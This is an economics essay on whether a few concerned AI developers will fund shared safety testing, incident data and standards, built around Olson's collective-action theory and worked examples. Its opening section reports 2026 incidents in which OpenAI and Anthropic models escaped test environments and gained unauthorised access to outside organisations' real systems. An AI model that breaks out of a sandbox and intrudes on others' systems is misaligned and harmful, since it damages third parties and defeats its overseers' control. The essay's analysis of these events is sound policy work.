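# Can a Few Concerned AI Developers Supply Shared Safety Testing, Incident Data and Standards?

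## What the shared safety goods are and who could supply them

Companies that build advanced AI need ways to test their models for dangerous behaviour, records of past incidents, and common rules for testing and reporting. Much of this work helps every developer, whoever pays for it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Can a few developers that are very concerned about the risks supply these things for everybody? Would they supply more or less than a much larger group in which each member cares only a little?

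On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another company. Its rival Anthropic then reviewed its own test records, which comprised more than 141,000 transcripts according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

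OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a warning without charge. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic credited the disclosure with prompting its search and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI bore the embarrassment, which continued when Chan (2026) reported Anthropic's findings ten days after the disclosure. The opening sentence of that report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, also recalled OpenAI's "rogue models". Anthropic in turn urged other labs to search their own records.

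### Public goods and free riding

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can keep out people who have not paid. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give an international example of each combination in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can keep others out and each buyer depletes it. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because anyone can fish them, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can shut out non-subscribers, but one subscriber's use leaves no less for the others. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can shut a country out of it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest.

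Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good while others pay for it. Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to build and would save each of six developers $4 million in avoided accidents. Together they would save $24 million, so the test is worth building. But a developer that built it alone would spend $10 million to save $4 million, and each of the six does best if the other five pay. Blomquist and colleagues expect this pattern in AI, since the benefits of safety spread widely while the costs fall on the company that does the work. They reason partly by analogy with climate change and with medical supplies during COVID-19, so they can predict that companies will supply too little safety, but not how large the shortfall will be.

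In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) notes that private and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and using it leaves no less for others. The supplier can then limit the good to contributors. The owners of several goods that matter for AI safety can choose to supply them this way.

### Testing, incident data and standards

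Testing covers methods (what to measure and how), tools (the question sets, software and simulated networks used to measure it) and results (what a particular model did). One developer's use of a test doesn't stop others from using it, although test questions that leak into training data lose much of their value because a model may have learned the answers. Whether outsiders can use a test depends mostly on whether it is published. A company can keep a tool in-house or license it, but once it has published a method, it has little control over who copies it. Results are the easiest part to withhold because, before release, only the developer and those it invites can examine the model.

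Incident data covers failures, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and vulnerabilities (weaknesses that somebody could exploit). Unlike testing results, it usually comes from unplanned events. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates two channels for it. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that crosses a defined threshold. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A near miss will often fall below the reporting threshold, in which case others learn of it only if the developer volunteers it.

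Reading an incident record does not use it up, but its holder can easily keep it from outsiders. That is sometimes sensible, because a precise account of how to defeat a model's safeguards also helps attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to share material that is "too sensitive to release publicly" with a wider set of recipients, which makes such data a club good by design. The private stock is probably large. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. There are also public collections. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry on the same July case in an open incident monitor. Anyone can read it, but a public monitor can include only what someone has made public, and Anthropic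 did so in this case.

Standards are common rules for how to test, what to report and who may audit. One company's use of a written standard leaves no less of it for others, and the standard usually becomes more useful as more companies follow it, because their results become comparable. Companies that don't pay can still read and copy a published standard, but the body that issues it can refuse them a certificate or a role in drafting. A single company can pay for the drafting, but this adds very little safety if its rivals don't adopt the standard.

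### Holding back one's own development

Slowing AI development is different from supplying any of these goods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also slow the rate at which they improve their models. He groups his proposals by who has to take part. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, access similar to its employees'. Limits on the pace of progress require the other developers in democratic countries to take part, with government support for some kinds of coordination, and a global arrangement also requires authoritarian governments.

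Anthropic did take one step of restraint on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to safety work, including alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. These steps may well make the public safer, but the delay gives rivals time to catch up without giving them any tests, data or standards. What the reassigned employees learn will become a shared good only if Anthropic publishes it.

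This is why a developer usually gives up more through restraint than by sharing safety work. Publishing a test takes work and perhaps gives up a small advantage, while delaying a model gives up sales and possibly the developer's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, though this is the company's own account. However, in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, so investors did not treat it as a plain loss. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and one price movement is weak evidence of what the six-week delay will cost.

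Restraint also depends more heavily on what others do. A pause can lose much of its value if a competitor takes the lead, while a published test stays useful to those who use it even if a Chinese developer ignores it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown is unlikely to be enough. One can doubt the estimate of years and still accept the reasoning.

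### Who could supply them

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have pressed hardest for common standards. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three were planning their own standards body. All three are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Other large American firms, namely Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, are also frontier developers to varying degrees.

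Six of these seven, all but SpaceX, make up the Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a US House committee in June 2026, names the same six members. The Forum's *Our mission* sets out three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Member fees fund the Forum, and it does not lobby. According to its *Membership*, a firm that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for managing their risks, support outside safety research, and commit to at least three years of financial support. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18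 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, all open to non-members. Members also have a private agreement to share information about threats. The Forum therefore supplies both public goods, in its publications, and a club good, in the threat information, but its entry rules exclude firms with no safety record, whose failures might be the most instructive.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. Nor do most developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though Amazon and Meta have released such models. Developers outside the Forum can use whatever it publishes. They can also draw on American models more directly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Meserole told the committee that distillation carries over the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards. The Forum's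 members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but his point still matters for free riding, because capabilities can spread faster than the safety work that went with them.

Governments can fund shared goods through taxes or compel others to supply them. The UK AI Security Institute has built a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into, and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, as well as a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might set safety standards for its own benefit and help others as a side effect. They add that governments acting separately could make the race between them worse.

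Users and the wider public have the most to lose in total and are the least able to supply shared safety goods themselves. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have weak defences against AI-assisted attacks. These organisations cannot inspect an unreleased model and may not know when they have an incident to report. In two of Anthropic's three July cases, the victims learned of the intrusion from Anthropic.

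### A few large stakes or many small ones

The distribution of concern can matter as much as its total. If the $10 million test still had an overall benefit of $24 million, but one developer would save $14 million and the other five $2 million each, the first developer would now build the test alone and come out $4 million ahead, and the others would benefit without paying. If the same $24 million were spread over a million users, at $24 each, probably nobody would build the test, because no user would pay $10 million to save $24 and somebody would first have to organise a collection. The developer with $14 million at stake is an intense demander, an actor that values the good much more than most others do. The million users have diffuse concern, which is large in total but small for each user. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group with a member willing to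 supply some of the good alone.

A large group can still supply a shared good when its members get something for themselves by joining. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents, reported 305 member organisations within a year of its launch. Much of its work is on making different companies' agents work together, which directly benefits firms that sell agents. The private benefit from safety standards is less certain, but industry groups aimed at safety keep forming, such as the alliance described in SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

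A developer may be strongly concerned about safety for several reasons. It may fear that an accident will drive away customers, or that a rival's accident will bring harsh regulation on everyone, or its leaders may believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to entrusting the pace of AI to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei's own account openly mixes principle with self-interest. He says that job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which competitors then take an interest in. The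 motive hardly matters for a single payment, because a test built for publicity still works. It matters more for how long a company keeps paying, since fear of regulation can fade when a bill fails.

Under any of these motives, statements of concern are a poor guide to willingness to contribute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, which required nothing of either. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that after the November essay, OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace without committing to concrete measures, while Anthropic had backed its own call with a six-week delay and the reassignment of 100 employees. The money that companies put into common projects is another rough measure. According to Meserole's testimony, the Forum's funding for research and evaluations was more than $10 million in nearly three years,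 excluding members' in-house safety work. By comparison, Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in a share sale that November.

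## Theory: when the most concerned few will pay

Most work on why some groups supply themselves with shared goods and others don't starts from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson considered each member separately and asked which, if any, would gain by paying for the good alone.

### Olson's condition

Let *C* be the cost of the good, *G* its total value to the group and *g* its value to one member. Under Olson's rule, the member will supply the good alone if its share of the group's gain, *g*/*G*, exceeds the cost as a share of that gain, *C*/*G*. In the earlier case, a $10 million safety test is worth a total of $24 million to six developers, so the cost is 42% of the gain. A developer that gains $14 million gets 58% of the total and builds the test, while one that gains $4 million gets 17% and doesn't.

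*G* appears on both sides, so the rule reduces to *g* > *C*, meaning that a member pays if the good is worth more to it than the good costs. Olson kept the longer form because he wanted to study group size, and in the groups he had in mind a member's share shrinks as others join. But the short form does not include the number of members, which matters for the later dispute about whether large groups do worse.

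Olson concluded that even a group with a member willing to pay for a shared good normally ends up with too little of it, because the payer counts only its own benefit and so stops buying too early. Suppose one more unit of the good costs *c* and is worth *w* to the whole group. The group should buy it whenever *w* is greater than *c*, but a member that gets 40% of the benefit, acting alone, buys it only if 40% of *w* is greater than *c*.

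Olson called a group privileged if at least one member meets his condition. In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the good alone, but there are few enough members to notice whether each of the others is contributing. Such a group may get the good, but only with some agreement or organisation. A latent group has so many members that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. It acts only if something other than the good itself rewards those who contribute or punishes those who don't. Olson called this a selective incentive. Compulsory trade union membership is an example.

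The seven large American AI developers are few enough to watch one another, so they form either a privileged or an intermediate group, depending on how much the most concerned developer cares. The users of AI systems are much closer to a latent group.

### Six firms and a shared test

An example with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall can be. Six firms can buy units of safety testing at 10 each, and all six can use whatever any one of them buys. A firm values *x* units at *v* × ln(1 + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *v* measures how much that firm cares. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Firm A has a *v* of 90, B has 50, C has 30, and D, E and F have 10 each, for a total of 200.

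At *x* units, a little more testing is worth *v*/(1 + *x*) per unit to a firm. A buys until 90/(1 + *x*) falls to the unit cost of 10, which happens at 8 units. B would have bought 4 units on its own, but with 8 already there, a further unit is worth less than 6 to B, so B buys nothing, and neither do the other four. The best amount for all six together is 19 units, where 200/(1 + *x*) equals 10.

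| Who buys | Units bought | Net gain to all six firms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8 | 359 |
| A and B jointly | 13 | 398 |
| A, B and C jointly | 16 | 407 |
| All six jointly | 19 | 409 |

A alone supplies 8 units when the best amount is 19, yet the six firms still get 88% of the net gain they could have had, because the early units are the most valuable. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira found in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* that diminishing returns of this kind also make it most likely that a few members will supply a good for others who do nothing. If the first few tests were almost useless until somebody had built a full set, A's 8 units would give the firms a much smaller share of the possible gain.

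If the same total of 200 is spread over 40 actors with a *v* of 5 each, the best amount is still 19 units, but nobody buys any, because even the first bit of testing is worth only 5 per unit to each actor and costs 10. Eighteen of them would have to pool their money to buy the 8 units that A buys alone. If the 200 were spread over a million users, more than 50,000 would have to organise before buying even a fraction of a unit was worth the cost to them.

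The most concerned firm, A, pays the whole bill of 80 and gets 45% of the benefit, which leaves it ahead by 118. B cares a little over half as much and pays nothing, but is ahead by 110. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, where "great" means having a lot at stake. He put "exploitation" in quotation marks and denied that any moral conclusion follows, because the small members, like the large one, are only doing what suits them.

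### Why the keenest member bargains badly

A would do better if it could commit to buying nothing. B would then buy 4 units for its own use, and A would benefit from them for free, gaining 145 instead of 118. But B knows that A wants 8 units and will make up any shortfall, so B waits for A to buy them.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, saw the same weakness in the United States' position in NATO. An American threat to stop spending on defence unless the allies paid more would have been hard to believe, because carrying it out would have badly hurt the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that the larger country has less to gain from bargaining hard, because it can extract little from a small ally.

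The order in which members commit can also matter. *Research*, a page of abstracts of work by Pamela Oliver and her co-authors, includes the finding that, with diminishing returns, contributions are highest if the least interested members give first. An AI developer that announces early that it will fund safety work whatever its rivals do reverses that order. The announcement may be honest and even admirable, but rivals learn from it that they can wait to contribute.

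Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on alliances and international bodies. They expected members with larger economies to spend a larger percentage of their income on a common defence, because such members normally place a higher absolute value on it. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, and the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49. Among 97 members of the United Nations, those with larger economies also tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or to exceed them, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation was strong in one set of data but not statistically significant in another.

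The NATO figures are only moderate evidence for the theory. The American defence budget also paid for commitments outside the alliance, and Portugal, with the second-smallest economy of the 14, spent 7.7%, partly to hold on to Angola. "An Economic Theory of Alliances" uses Portugal to illustrate another point, that a member with private reasons to contribute will give more than its share of the common benefit would suggest. It draws the odd but logical conclusion that some suspicion among allies can enlarge an alliance's forces.

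Olson and Zeckhauser used size only as a stand-in for how much a member values the good. If two countries had equal incomes but one was more worried about the enemy, they expected the more worried country to pay a larger share of the cost than its share of the benefits. This case is the relevant one for AI developers, whose differences in concern may have little to do with their size.

### Sharing the cost of each extra unit

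As a remedy, they proposed that members split the cost of every additional unit in proportion to what each gains from it. NATO did something like this for common depots and pipelines, with each member paying a negotiated percentage of the cost. For these facilities the pattern reversed, and larger economies tended to pay a smaller percentage of their income (a correlation of −0.54). However, the depots and pipelines stood mostly on the territory of the smaller European members, which eventually came to own them, so these members had a reason besides cost sharing to contribute generously.

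In the six-firm example, the remedy works in theory. A pays 45% of the cost of each unit, B 25%, C 15%, and D, E and F 5% each. At those prices, every firm separately wants 19 units, so they agree on the quantity.

B, however, would be worse off under the scheme, netting 102 instead of the 110 it gets if A keeps paying for 8 units alone. C, D, E and F also lose by joining. The formula might look fair if every firm started from nothing, but these five already get 8 units free. All six gain only if A keeps paying for the first 8 units by itself and the firms share the cost of the other 11. The most concerned member therefore has to accept its unequal burden as the starting point for negotiation.

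### Coalitions that form and then lose members

Sometimes no single member will pay, but a few can gain by paying together. In a 1973 essay on choices such as whether hockey players wear helmets, Thomas Schelling asked how many people have to cooperate before they do better than if nobody had, even though everyone else carries on as before. The smallest such group is the minimum coalition. Russell Hardin developed the idea in *Collective Action* (1982) for groups whose members have unequal stakes. He proved that the minimum coalition is smaller when stakes are more unequal, because a few members with large stakes can cover the cost.

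In the six-firm example, the minimum coalition is A by itself. If there is also a start-up cost of 120, say for building a simulated network on which to run the tests, A's net gain of 118 no longer covers it, although the six firms together would still be 289 ahead at the best level. A then needs one partner. Any of the other five would do, even D, but a coalition of B and C without A would lose money. The fixed cost has changed the group from privileged to intermediate, and each of the five potential partners would prefer that one of the other four join A.

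Even after a group has started, a member may gain by leaving. In the version without a start-up cost, if A, B and C agree to buy 16 units and split the bill of 160 by value, C pays 28 and nets about 57. If C leaves and A and B buy 13 units, the best number for the two of them, C pays nothing and nets about 79.

B now has a reason to leave too. In a coalition of two with costs split by value, B nets 86, but it would net 110 by leaving A to pay for 8 units alone. Once B leaves, the group is back where it began. C would then net 66, more than the 57 it netted as a member of the full coalition, so a threat that the whole agreement will collapse wouldn't keep C in.

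A better division of costs removes part of the problem. If A pays for the first 8 units and the three firms split only the cost of the other 8 by value, C nets 71, more than the 66 it would get if the coalition collapsed. But C does best, netting 79, if it leaves and A and B continue. They probably would, because they are better off buying 13 units together than letting A buy 8, so C has good reason not to believe them if they threaten to stop.

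So a coalition needs something besides agreement on the good's value to hold it together, such as a benefit that only members receive, a penalty for leaving, or a way to keep non-payers from using the good. Hardin had some hope that people who expect to deal with each other again would settle into a convention of contributing as long as the others do. Such a convention can work among a handful of firms that can see what the others are doing, but members must still punish any firm that stops contributing, in ways that may hurt themselves.

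### Crowding out

If a government or charity supplies some testing because the keenest firm buys too little, that firm may buy even less, which economists call crowding out. In the six-firm example, if an outside funder provides 3 units, A cuts its purchase from 8 to 5 and the total stays at 8. If the funder provides 10, A stops buying and the total rises by only 2. To get to 19 units, the funder has to pay for all 19.

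*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good leaves its total supply unchanged, because those who gain money increase their contributions by exactly as much as the others reduce theirs. On this reasoning, moving a small amount of money from one developer that funds shared safety work to another that also funds it would not change the total amount of that work.

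Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the result holds only if the transfer stays among contributors and does not turn any of them into non-contributors. A transfer from non-contributors can benefit everyone. They describe work by Cornes and Sandler in which two people who give nothing to the public good each hand a dollar to the one person who does. The giver spends part of the extra income on the public good, and everyone gains if the increase is worth more than a dollar to each of the other two.

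Lowering the price can also help. Suppose that B, C, D, E and F together pay 1 of the 10 that each unit costs. A then pays 9 per unit and buys a ninth unit. The five pay 9 in total and gain nearly 12 from the extra unit, and A is better off too. This is a much better use of outside money than handing over finished tests, at least while A is still willing to buy. But the subsidy is also a shared good, so each of the five would like the other four to pay for it.

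The offset may not be exact in practice, because it depends partly on contributors knowing one another's means. Barbieri and Malueg found that when incomes are private information, private giving can fall by less than, as much as or more than the outside contribution. A deeper doubt is whether contributors care only about the total supplied and not about their own part in it. Bernheim (1986) showed that this assumption has untenable implications. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that, under the same assumption, the fraction of people who give should shrink towards zero as an economy grows. This fits the facts about charity so badly that Andreoni concluded that donors must have other motives as well.

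AI companies have other motives too. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and a company that publishes safety tests partly to attract staff still has that reason when others publish theirs. Complete crowding out is therefore the pessimistic extreme, but some is still likely where a company pays mainly to have the test and a free one would do as well.

### Those who pay also choose

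Olson's account makes the keenest member look like a victim, but political scientists who study small groups with strong preferences tend to describe them as powerful. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn et al., 2012) argues that American parties are coalitions of "intense policy demanders", meaning interest groups and activists who care far more about particular policies than ordinary voters do. These groups do the work of choosing candidates, and because most voters aren't watching closely, they can choose ones who will serve their demands. They therefore have disproportionate influence, though they also bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

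Olson and Zeckhauser noticed a version of this in alliances. A country may supply extra forces in return for more influence over alliance policy. The policy then suits that country better, so it values the alliance more and contributes even more, while the countries that gave way value it less and cut back. Similarly, if one AI developer pays for most of a shared set of tests, the tests will probably cover the dangers that worry that developer and run most easily on its own systems. In the example, this raises A's *v* and lowers everyone else's, so the others have a little less reason to use the tests or pay for them.

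James Q. Wilson gave the best-known account of how this works in law-making in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or are spread over many. A legal duty to test AI models concentrates the costs on a few developers and spreads the benefits over the public. Wilson expected the few to fight such measures hard, and the measures to pass mainly when a skilled advocate, often helped by a scandal or disaster, could rouse the public. When a few people benefit and the costs are spread over many, the few press for the measure and hardly anybody else notices.

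Voluntary supply by a keen developer avoids the fight, because nobody pays without choosing to. But a standard can create Wilson's second situation. Large developers might favour a rule that they can meet cheaply and a small entrant can't, while millions of customers bear the cost through higher prices. Strong support from a few developers can get a standard written, but it is also a reason to check the contents carefully.

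### Does a larger group do worse?

Olson thought larger groups were less likely to provide a shared good, for three reasons: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any small subset is less likely to gain enough to justify paying for the good, and organising costs more. Critics have attacked this part of his theory more than any other.

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that a larger group doesn't necessarily end up with less of a collective good in absolute terms, which is a separate question from whether it falls further short of its best level. When newcomers contribute, existing members cut back, but usually by less than the newcomers give, because the free supply leaves them better off and they use some of that gain to have more of the good. The total therefore rises with group size if newcomers can use the good without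 taking it away from others. It falls if members compete for a fixed benefit, as firms in a cartel do.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, went further, arguing that the effect of group size depends on whether the cost rises with the number of users. If members of a university department share computer terminals that cost $500 each, buying one in a department of 10 gives the buyer only a tenth of full additional access. The buyer would therefore have to value full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, the figure is $50,000, so Olson is right that a larger group makes the purchase less likely. But if one licence lets the whole department use a piece of software, the buyer's own benefit and cost are the same whether 10 colleagues use it or 100. This case follows the short form of Olson's own rule, *g* > *C*, which does not include the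 number of members.

If a group's size doesn't discourage its members from contributing, a larger group can have an advantage because it is more likely to include someone unusually willing and able to pay. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay for a computer network connection alone. A group of 10 then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is practically certain to include one.

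Oliver and Marwell make a similar point about goods that need several contributors. Suppose a program costs $125 and users would give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If most would give a little and a few would give a lot, the minimum number is 15 in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. With a symmetrical spread, the minimum falls only from 20 to 16. They attribute the difference to skewness. Their text gives both distributions the same standard deviation, but the skewed one they print is more than twice as spread out as the symmetrical one. Part of the effect must therefore come from the greater spread, though the direction of the result isn't in doubt.

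Olson had seen the possibility and dismissed it in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial". If millions of people joined a group in which one member already paid for a cheap good, he wrote, that member would go on paying, but the supply would be a minute fraction of what the enlarged group needed. The six-firm example supports both Chamberlin's point that the supply needn't fall and Olson's that the shortfall grows. If 60 more firms like D join, each with a *v* of 10, A still buys 8 units, so nobody is worse off and the 60 new firms benefit. But the best amount rises from 19 units to 79, and the group gets 62% of its possible net gain instead of 88%.

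If we instead add one firm whose *v* is 200, it buys 19 units by itself, more than double what A supplied. The 60 small newcomers added nothing, although their combined concern was three times as large. So we can predict little from the number of developers until we know how concern is distributed among them. Oliver and Marwell accept that if everyone's interest and resources are equally small, collective action will generally not happen in a group of any size.

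The effect of adding more AI developers depends largely on why they are concerned. If a firm fears losing customers after an accident, its stake is tied to its market share, so dividing the market among more firms gives each less reason to pay. In this case, as in Olson's theory, a few big firms are better than many small ones. If a firm's leaders fear a catastrophe that would harm everyone, another competitor doesn't reduce that fear, and each additional developer is another chance of finding leaders who will pay. Suppose one developer in ten cares that much. Seven developers then have about a 52% chance of including at least one, and 70 have a chance of more than 99%. This calculation assumes that each developer's concern is independent of the others', which it isn't, since people may found or join a company because they are worried. It also leaves out what a company loses by making its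 rivals safer, and it applies better to tests that anyone can add to than to a standard that fails when its least careful adopter does.

One clear advantage of the small group is that its members can find each other. Oliver and Marwell point out that the few large contributors in a big population must be in touch before they can act together. The heads of seven AI companies already know one another. Among a million users, concern is unlikely to be spread as evenly as it was over the 40 actors in the example. A large bank or a hospital chain may have far more at stake than an ordinary customer, and perhaps enough to pay for a test. These users are the most likely to act on a concern that many share, but they would need to find partners and, for many tests, persuade a developer to let them examine its model.

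## Theory: how testing, incident data and standards differ

In the six-firm example, a unit of testing counted the same whoever bought it, and total testing was the sum of those units. Contributions to many other shared goods don't add up this way. Once one laboratory has found a vaccine, a second laboratory that finds the same vaccine adds very little. If only five of six farmers maintain their stretches of a sea wall, water still gets in through the sixth stretch.

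### Three ways that contributions combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three kinds of public good in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the walls of a city. If safety depends on the strength of one wall that everybody helps to build, the wall is a summation good, and the total of all contributions determines how safe the city is. If attackers will come over the lowest part of the wall, it is a weakest-link good, and the smallest contribution determines safety. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its defence is a best-shot good, and the largest contribution determines safety.

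Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions undersupply best-shot goods the most and weakest-link goods the least. Everyone except the largest contributor to a best-shot good can contribute nothing and be no worse off, because only the largest contribution counts. Nobody can rely on others in this way to supply a weakest-link good, since the smallest contribution sets its level. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports the same order in laboratory experiments.

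That ranking can mislead when a few members care far more than the rest. In Varian's model, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of both summation and best-shot goods, and the others give nothing. The member with the lowest ratio sets the level of a weakest-link good. A very concerned developer therefore helps greatly with a best-shot good but may not raise the level of a weakest-link good at all.

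Suppose that testing were a weakest-link good, so that all six firms were only as safe as the firm with the least, and that each firm had to buy its own at 10 a unit. D, E and F value the first unit at no more than its cost, so they would buy none, and any testing that A, B and C bought would achieve nothing. If all six bought 2 units, A would gain 79 after costs, while D, E and F would each lose 9. A could pay those three firms 27 in total to take part and still be 52 ahead. The firm that values a weakest-link good most therefore does best to spend its money on the firms that value it least.

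Scott Barrett applied the three types to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Knowing how to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because an American charity paid for the research and the whole world uses the result. Cutting greenhouse gases is a summation good. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the effort fails if the disease survives in one country. Barrett expected a one-off good to be supplied if at least one country met Olson's condition. A review of his later book, *Why Cooperate?*, treats this as less certain, because leaders would rather let another country pay if it can afford to. This is a real danger when several countries would each be willing to pay, but less so when only one would.

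Smallpox eradication shows that a weakest-link good can be hard to supply even when it is cheap. Barrett cites figures of about $98 million for foreign assistance over roughly ten years, and about $150 million a year for the benefit to the United States alone. The United States could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money within a year. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the programme nearly failed.

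### Writing a test and running it

A published test method is close to a best-shot good. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, put the technical problems of AI safety in this class and thought that governments would probably try seriously to solve them if they weren't racing one another. If six developers each write a test for the same danger, all of them will want to use the best one, so most of the work on the other five is wasted. Forty poor tests from mildly concerned companies can't replace one good test.

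Testing is an imperfect fit for the best-shot category because there are many dangers. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon reveals little about its skill at hacking, so the whole stock of tests is more like a summation good, even if each test is a best-shot good. A second test for the same danger can also be a useful check on the first. And tests become outdated as models improve, so somebody has to keep paying for new ones.

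A testing method protects people only when a developer applies it to a particular model and acts on the result. One developer's results provide little information about another's model. Blomquist and colleagues note that the expertise to develop and apply safety knowledge remains in a few institutions and regions. An expert testing one model can't spend that time on another. A developer that publishes a method saves its rivals some work, but they still have to test their own models. If a single untested model could harm everyone, running tests is close to a weakest-link good.

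### Pooling incidents

Incident data is closer to a summation good, because each case adds to what developers can learn from the others. But the first few cases may be worth more pooled than held separately. Suppose engineers recognise a new kind of failure only after seeing two cases, and each firm can expect 0.5 cases a quarter. If cases arise independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so with *m* expected cases, the chance of seeing at least two is 1 − (1 + *m*)e^(−*m*).

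| Firms that pool their cases | Expected cases in a quarter | Chance of recognising the failure | Percentage points that the latest firm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 26% | 17 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 44% | 18 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 59% | 15 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% | 12 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 80% | 9 |

If the six firms kept their cases to themselves, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of them recognised the failure, and the others still wouldn't know about it.

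The number of cases collected can be a misleading measure of how much developers learn from them. One well-documented case is sometimes enough to prompt action, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records, while a hundred vague reports may teach nobody anything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. Somebody has to work out why each incident happened and then look for patterns across many of them. Developers hold most of the details needed for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack activity logs and information about the systems and tools involved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes developers' own data as deep but not broad, since each developer has detailed logs of its own systems' failures and little on anybody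 else's.

A good pool of incident data also depends partly on a standard, because firms must describe their cases in compatible terms for anyone to notice that two cases are alike. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, but adds that AI harms often lack such clear categories.

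### Writing a standard and following it

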